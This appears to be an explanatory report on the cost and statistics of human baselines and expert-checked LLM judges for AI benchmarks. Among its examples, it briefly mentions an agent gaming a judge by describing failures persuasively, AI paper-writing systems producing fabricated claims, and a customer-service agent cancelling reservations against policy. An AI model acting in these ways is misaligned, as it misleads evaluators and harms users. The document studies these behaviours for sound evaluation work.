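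People also had four times as long as the agents' usual 12 hours, as joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a post by METR staff. More time probably wouldn't have helped o1 much. When Starace and colleagues let it run for 36 hours, its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the humans took the lead after 24 hours. A newer model might use the extra time better.

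Even when agents and humans get equal hours, an agent's result against an eight-hour human baseline depends partly on how many attempts the researchers pay for. RE-Bench agents can usually see their score as they work, so a program can launch many short attempts and keep the best. According to joelbkr, scores kept improving as METR added attempts.

### Two baselines from 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model or human expert only proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. A program scores the results on eight tasks, each with a budget of 40 GPU-hours.

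RE-Bench recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review. This makes the baseline stronger, because if experts read up on a topic during the attempt, their results partly reflect how quickly they learn it. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

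Expert attempts took a median of 67 hours and cost an average of $9,123 each, including salary at $119 an hour. The 24 attempts therefore cost about $219,000 in total and, if the median time is close to the mean, took roughly 1,600 hours. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, or about 240 hours in total.

Experts spent some of that time learning the test's rules. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment proposals per human run, compared with 0.5 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It rejected the human proposals mostly because they left out necessary details. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten. Rejected proposals used no GPU time, but the experts still spent time writing them.

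Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline, so weaker experts did not lower it. By their measure, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with GPU time as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at an average cost of $282 per run.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, collected a much cheaper baseline for three program-scored biology tasks. They hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, gave them up to five hours per task and paid $200 per completed task. They banned AI help and enforced the ban by using screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork and comparing submissions with answers from models.

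The baseliners spent 175 hours in total. There were 34 scored submissions and two incomplete ones. If the hours cover all 36 submissions, the average per submission was 4.9 hours, almost the time limit, and the pay was about $41 an hour. Many baseliners were probably still working when their time ran out.

The human averages on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median human on all three. The models therefore outperform a typical qualified biologist who has five hours, but the same person might do much better with ten.

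| Benchmark | Human time per attempt | AI help | Human score used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | About 8 hours | Allowed | Mean of the 7–9-hour attempts |
| PaperBench | Up to 48 tracked hours | Allowed | Best of three |
| TasteVal | Median of 67 hours | Not for designing or interpreting experiments | Best of at least two |
| ABC-Bench | Up to 5 hours | Banned | Mean and median |

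A claim that a model "beats human experts" can therefore mean anything from beating a typical person's five-hour attempt to beating the best of several people's 67-hour attempts. Of the four human baselines, TasteVal's is the hardest to dismiss, but it also takes by far the most expert time per attempt.

### Long tasks without measured times

Newer models can complete longer tasks, so the most useful human baselines now take more expert hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) enlarged METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14 before, and the other 26 have estimates. Several of the five are probably RE-Bench tasks, which all count as exactly eight hours, so the suite may contain almost no measured times longer than eight hours.

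Three eight-hour attempts at each of the other 26 tasks would take 624 hours and cost $62,400 at $100 an hour. That is a minimum, since many of the tasks are longer and people often fail them. Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners' success rates on long tasks were often below 50%, so timing three successes on such a task would take at least six attempts. Six full attempts at a task that takes a month of work (167 hours) would cost about $100,000.

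*APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, compared estimated task times with measured ones. Experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch, in an average of 1.37 hours. The average estimate for those tasks was 1.70 hours, which was 24% too high. (The paper reports an error of 0.45 hours, or 33%, apparently because it compares the measured time with the 1.82-hour estimate for the whole benchmark.) The exercise took only about 132 hours and also uncovered minor problems in 10% of the tasks, so a human baseline can help validate tasks too.

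If METR's estimates for long tasks were also 24% too high, a 16-hour horizon would really be about 13 hours. The difference is about four weeks of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR reports for models since 2024. It is also small compared with the uncertainty from other sources. For example, METR estimates Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

A constant error would leave the trend unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would distort it. The APEX-Agents tasks are too short to show whether the error grows. Estimates can also be too low. Kwa and colleagues found that annotators underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest problems in SWE-bench Verified.

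Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Timing more people on the existing long tasks would make the estimates of their length more certain, but it would not be enough to make those measurements reliable, because the suite also contains too few tasks that the newest models fail.

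## Grading by model with a sample checked by experts

When no program can score the runs, many benchmarks have an automated judge grade every run and experts grade a sample to measure how often the judge is wrong. JudgeEval and the test of SPICE both measured the judge's accuracy this way. Researchers can also use the expert sample to correct the judge's scores.

### Correcting a pass rate

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good submissions that the judge passes (another name for recall), and specificity is the share of bad submissions that it fails. Together they determine the pass rate that the judge reports:

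> observed pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first product covers good submissions that pass, and the second covers bad ones that pass by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and also serves to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 passes 30% of an agent's runs:

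> (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.75 = 0.267

Out of 1,000 runs, about 267 are good. The judge passes 227 of those and 73 of the 733 bad ones, or 300 in total. It is wrong about 113 runs, but its errors partly cancel out, so the reported pass rate is only 3.3 points too high.

The distortion can be much larger for weak agents, because they produce more bad submissions that the judge could wrongly pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use an example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. That judge would pass 30% of submissions from an agent that never succeeds, so an observed pass rate of 30% corrects to zero. For agents with a true success rate above 75%, the same judge's scores are too low.

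### What the sample costs

To estimate an agreement rate of about 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, researchers need about 138 randomly chosen labels:

> 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² = 138

At 15 minutes each, that is 34.5 expert-hours, or $3,450 at $100 an hour.

These 138 labels, however, are too few to estimate the pass rate to within 5 points. With the judge from the first example, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of 7 points, because any error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity carries over. The experts' labels alone would give a margin of 7.4 points, so the judge would add almost no precision.

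The same labels are worth more if researchers look separately at the runs the judge passed and the runs it failed. In the example, experts would confirm about 76% of the passes and find that about 6% of the fails were good work:

> 0.30 × 0.756 + 0.70 × 0.057 = 0.267

The table shows how many labels each method needs to estimate this agent's pass rate to within 5 points, assuming the judge has graded a very large number of runs.

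| Method | Expert labels | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 300 | 75 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 273 | 68 |
| Separate estimates for passes and fails | 143 | 36 |

The time per label matters more than the choice of method. If experts graded a whole PaperBench submission for each label, at 12 hours each, 138 labels would take 1,656 hours, more than twice as long as grading all of a model's submissions by hand. Sampling single criteria takes far less time, but the criteria should come from many submissions, because a single error about one submission may lead the judge to misgrade dozens of its criteria.

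A random sample may also contain too few successes to estimate the judge's sensitivity. At the Remote Labor Index's original top score of 2.5%, a sample of 138 would include only three or four acceptable submissions. One remedy is to have experts check a larger share of the runs that the judge passed, then give each of those labels a lower weight.

### Error rates that change with the agent

All these calculations assume that the sample is random or correctly weighted, and that the experts' labels are right. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as correct and leave disagreement among labelers to future work.

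Researchers can measure a judge's error rates once and use them in the Rogan–Gladen correction for every later agent only if those rates stay the same. Suppose a new agent has the same true rate as the one in the example, 26.7%, but describes its failures more persuasively, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.90 to 0.80. The observed pass rate rises from 30% to 37.3%, a false gain of 7.3 points. Correcting with the old error rates gives 36.4%, so the new agent seems 9.8 points better than its predecessor. The correction enlarges the false gain because it divides by 0.75.

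The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J for judges that graded two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models reversed the result, and the confidence interval did not reveal the error. In mathematics, J was higher and varied less, at 0.64 and 0.67 for the better judge.

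Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. Experts would then have to repeat part of their work for each new model instead of doing it all once. The method with separate estimates for passes and fails also needs new labels for each model, which take about 36 hours per model in the example.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, where a model decided whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. Experts' labels gave a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume the same error rates for those pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested. The specificity is also based on only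 three errors, so the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty would matter a lot if similar pairs were rare.

### 120 labelled episodes from tau2-bench

In tau2-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers and can change bookings and orders in a database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations and compared four automatic evaluators with human labels on 120 of them.

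Im drew the 120 episodes from groups defined partly by how the evaluators had disagreed, and weighted each one by the number of episodes it represented. For example, if researchers label 20 episodes from a group of 600, each counts as 30. Two people independently judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the company's policy, and made the right decision about changing data. If each person spent 15 minutes per episode, this would take 60 expert-hours before any discussion, compared with 1,080 for all 2,160 episodes.

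The human labels imply a true success rate of about 57% on task correctness. The table compares three versions of the model judge with those labels. Its last three columns are calculated from the published error shares.

| Judge | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 58% | 0.26 | 1.00 | 15% |

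The first and last judges have the same agreement rate, but one passes nearly everything and the other fails most of the good work. The middle judge gets the overall pass rate right but misgrades about a quarter of the episodes. A report on a judge should therefore give sensitivity and specificity as well as agreement.

GPT-4.1-mini is also too poor a judge for the Rogan–Gladen correction. It passed 2,065 of the 2,160 episodes, or 95.6%. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the sample gives a success rate of about 73%, compared with 57% when calculated directly from the human labels. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is only 0.045 here, so an error of one percentage point in the observed pass rate moves the corrected rate by 22 points. It is better to use the experts' labels on their own in this case.

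On policy compliance, the four evaluators matched the human labels 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, but a rule that calls every episode compliant would match them 68.8% of the time. With 120 labels, the margins of error are about ten points, so the evaluators may not be worse than this rule.

The human labels on this question are also unreliable. The two annotators initially agreed on 65% of the 120 episodes. After they met to clarify the criterion and relabelled every episode, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa stayed at about 0.31. Labelling more episodes under the same criterion would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't make the labels more reliable. Im suggests splitting the policy into clauses that can be checked separately, which would probably help the annotators as well as the judges.

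### High agreement on narrow questions

*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports much better results for a judge of web agents. The benchmark has copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that mostly imitate different periods of the web. In one task, the agent must find how many sound bars cost less than $150, and the correct answer is two. The judge, GPT-5.1, receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer.

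People agreed with the judge on 197 of 200 randomly chosen runs (98.5%). If the sample was representative, the true rate is probably between 96% and 99.7%. Ishmam and Marino attribute this agreement to the low ambiguity of the tasks, which is plausible because the judge mostly has to compare a short answer with the correct one. For such questions, 200 labels are plenty, and each should take far less than 15 minutes.

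Even so, the result would be more informative if it came with the number of failed runs in the sample. The judge passed 98.6% of the runs that the team collected to train other agents. If the 200 runs had a similar success rate, a rule that passed every run would have agreed with people just as often.

The reference answers can also be wrong. The team later corrected five wrong answers among the 231 goals, or about 2%. If the human checkers relied on the same answers as the judge, they would have agreed with its wrong verdicts.

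In the current version of the benchmark, simple programs score 229 of the 231 goals by comparing words, numbers or lists, and the judge scores the other two.

### One evaluator and 720 verdicts

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) applies the same idea to longer answers. It has 130 web-research tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own judge agent, a program that uses a language model to check an average of 34 leaf criteria against the answer and the web pages it cites. Building the tasks and judge agents took at least 1,000 hours of human work.

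To test the judge agents, one person graded two answers to each of 15 randomly chosen tasks, giving 720 verdicts. The grader knew the tasks well but had not worked on the judge agents. At DevAI's pace of 64 seconds per requirement, the grading would take about 13 hours.

The evaluator and the judge agents disagreed on 35 verdicts. An experienced developer of judge agents reviewed these with the evaluator, and they concluded that the evaluator was wrong in 27 cases and the judge agents in 7. They left one case unresolved because two sources gave different years. The researchers therefore report that 99.03% of the judge agents' verdicts were correct.

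The raw agreement rate was 95.1%, so the claim depends on how the two people settled the disagreements. Many of the evaluator's errors were probably real, since checking long answers against web pages is tiring. But the developer knew which verdicts came from the judge and may have favoured them. Nobody rechecked the 685 verdicts on which the evaluator and the judge agreed, so any shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed. Rechecking a random 100 of those would take less than two hours at the same pace.

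The number of tasks is a bigger limitation than the number of verdicts. The evaluator approved all 15 rubrics, with minor suggestions for two. Because every task has a separate judge agent, these rubrics are a sample of 15 out of 130, and up to 22 of the 130 could be flawed without contradicting the result. Collecting more verdicts on the same 15 tasks wouldn't lower that limit of 22.

The researchers left out answers that failed completely. These are easy to grade and would have raised the agreement rate, so leaving them out probably made the test harder for the judge. The 99.03% agreement rate is therefore better evidence about difficult answers, but it is not an estimate for all answers.

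### Rejected papers that no person read

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) tested six AI systems that write research papers. The systems produced 45 papers, of which 8 were too short to review. Three automated reviewers assessed the other 37 and accepted 10. Three experts then reviewed each accepted paper. Their average ratings were between borderline reject and reject, and 59% of their reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

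This sample shows that automated acceptance was poor evidence of quality. It can't show how often the automated reviewers rejected good work, because no expert read the 27 rejected papers. Suppose 2 of the 10 accepted papers deserved acceptance. The reviewers' sensitivity would then be 100% if none of the rejected papers deserved it, but 40% if three did. A correction that treats passes and fails separately needs an estimate for each group, and this sample provides none for the fails.

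The selection also affects the comparison of scores. The experts' and automated reviewers' overall ratings of the 10 papers had a correlation of only 0.29. Since all 10 had passed the automated review, their automated scores probably varied less than those of the full set, which tends to lower a correlation. With so few papers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that automated review may be suitable for coarse filtering. But a filter's most serious mistake is to reject good work, and their experts could not check for this because they saw only papers that had passed.

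One expert review of each rejected paper would have filled the gap. At the pace of the unaided reviewers in the FactReview study (95.6 minutes per paper), that would have taken 43 hours, slightly less than the 48 hours for three reviews of each accepted paper.

### Rejecting a judge takes fewer labels than approving one

A small sample is often enough to show that a judge is unfit for a task. In the tau2-bench study, human annotators found 11 episodes in which the agent changed data when it should not have, for example by cancelling a reservation against the airline's rules. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, passed all 11. If these were a random sample of such episodes, its true miss rate would be at least 76% with 95% confidence, which is high enough to reject it for this task without collecting more labels.

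Approving a judge for the same purpose takes much more work. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of forbidden changes, experts would need 59 confirmed cases, and the judge would have to catch them all. Without added safeguards, such changes occurred in 11.1% of episodes, so a random sample would need about 530 episodes, which would take one expert about 133 hours to read at 15 minutes each. A program could cut this to just over 15 hours by listing the episodes in which the agent changed data when the task called for no change.

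Comparing agents with similar pass rates also requires a large sample. In the earlier example, 143 labels were enough to estimate one agent's pass rate to within 5 points. Estimating the difference between two similar agents to within 5 points takes about 286 labels for each, or 143 expert-hours for the pair. If one agent led by 30 points, a much smaller sample would be enough to show which was better.
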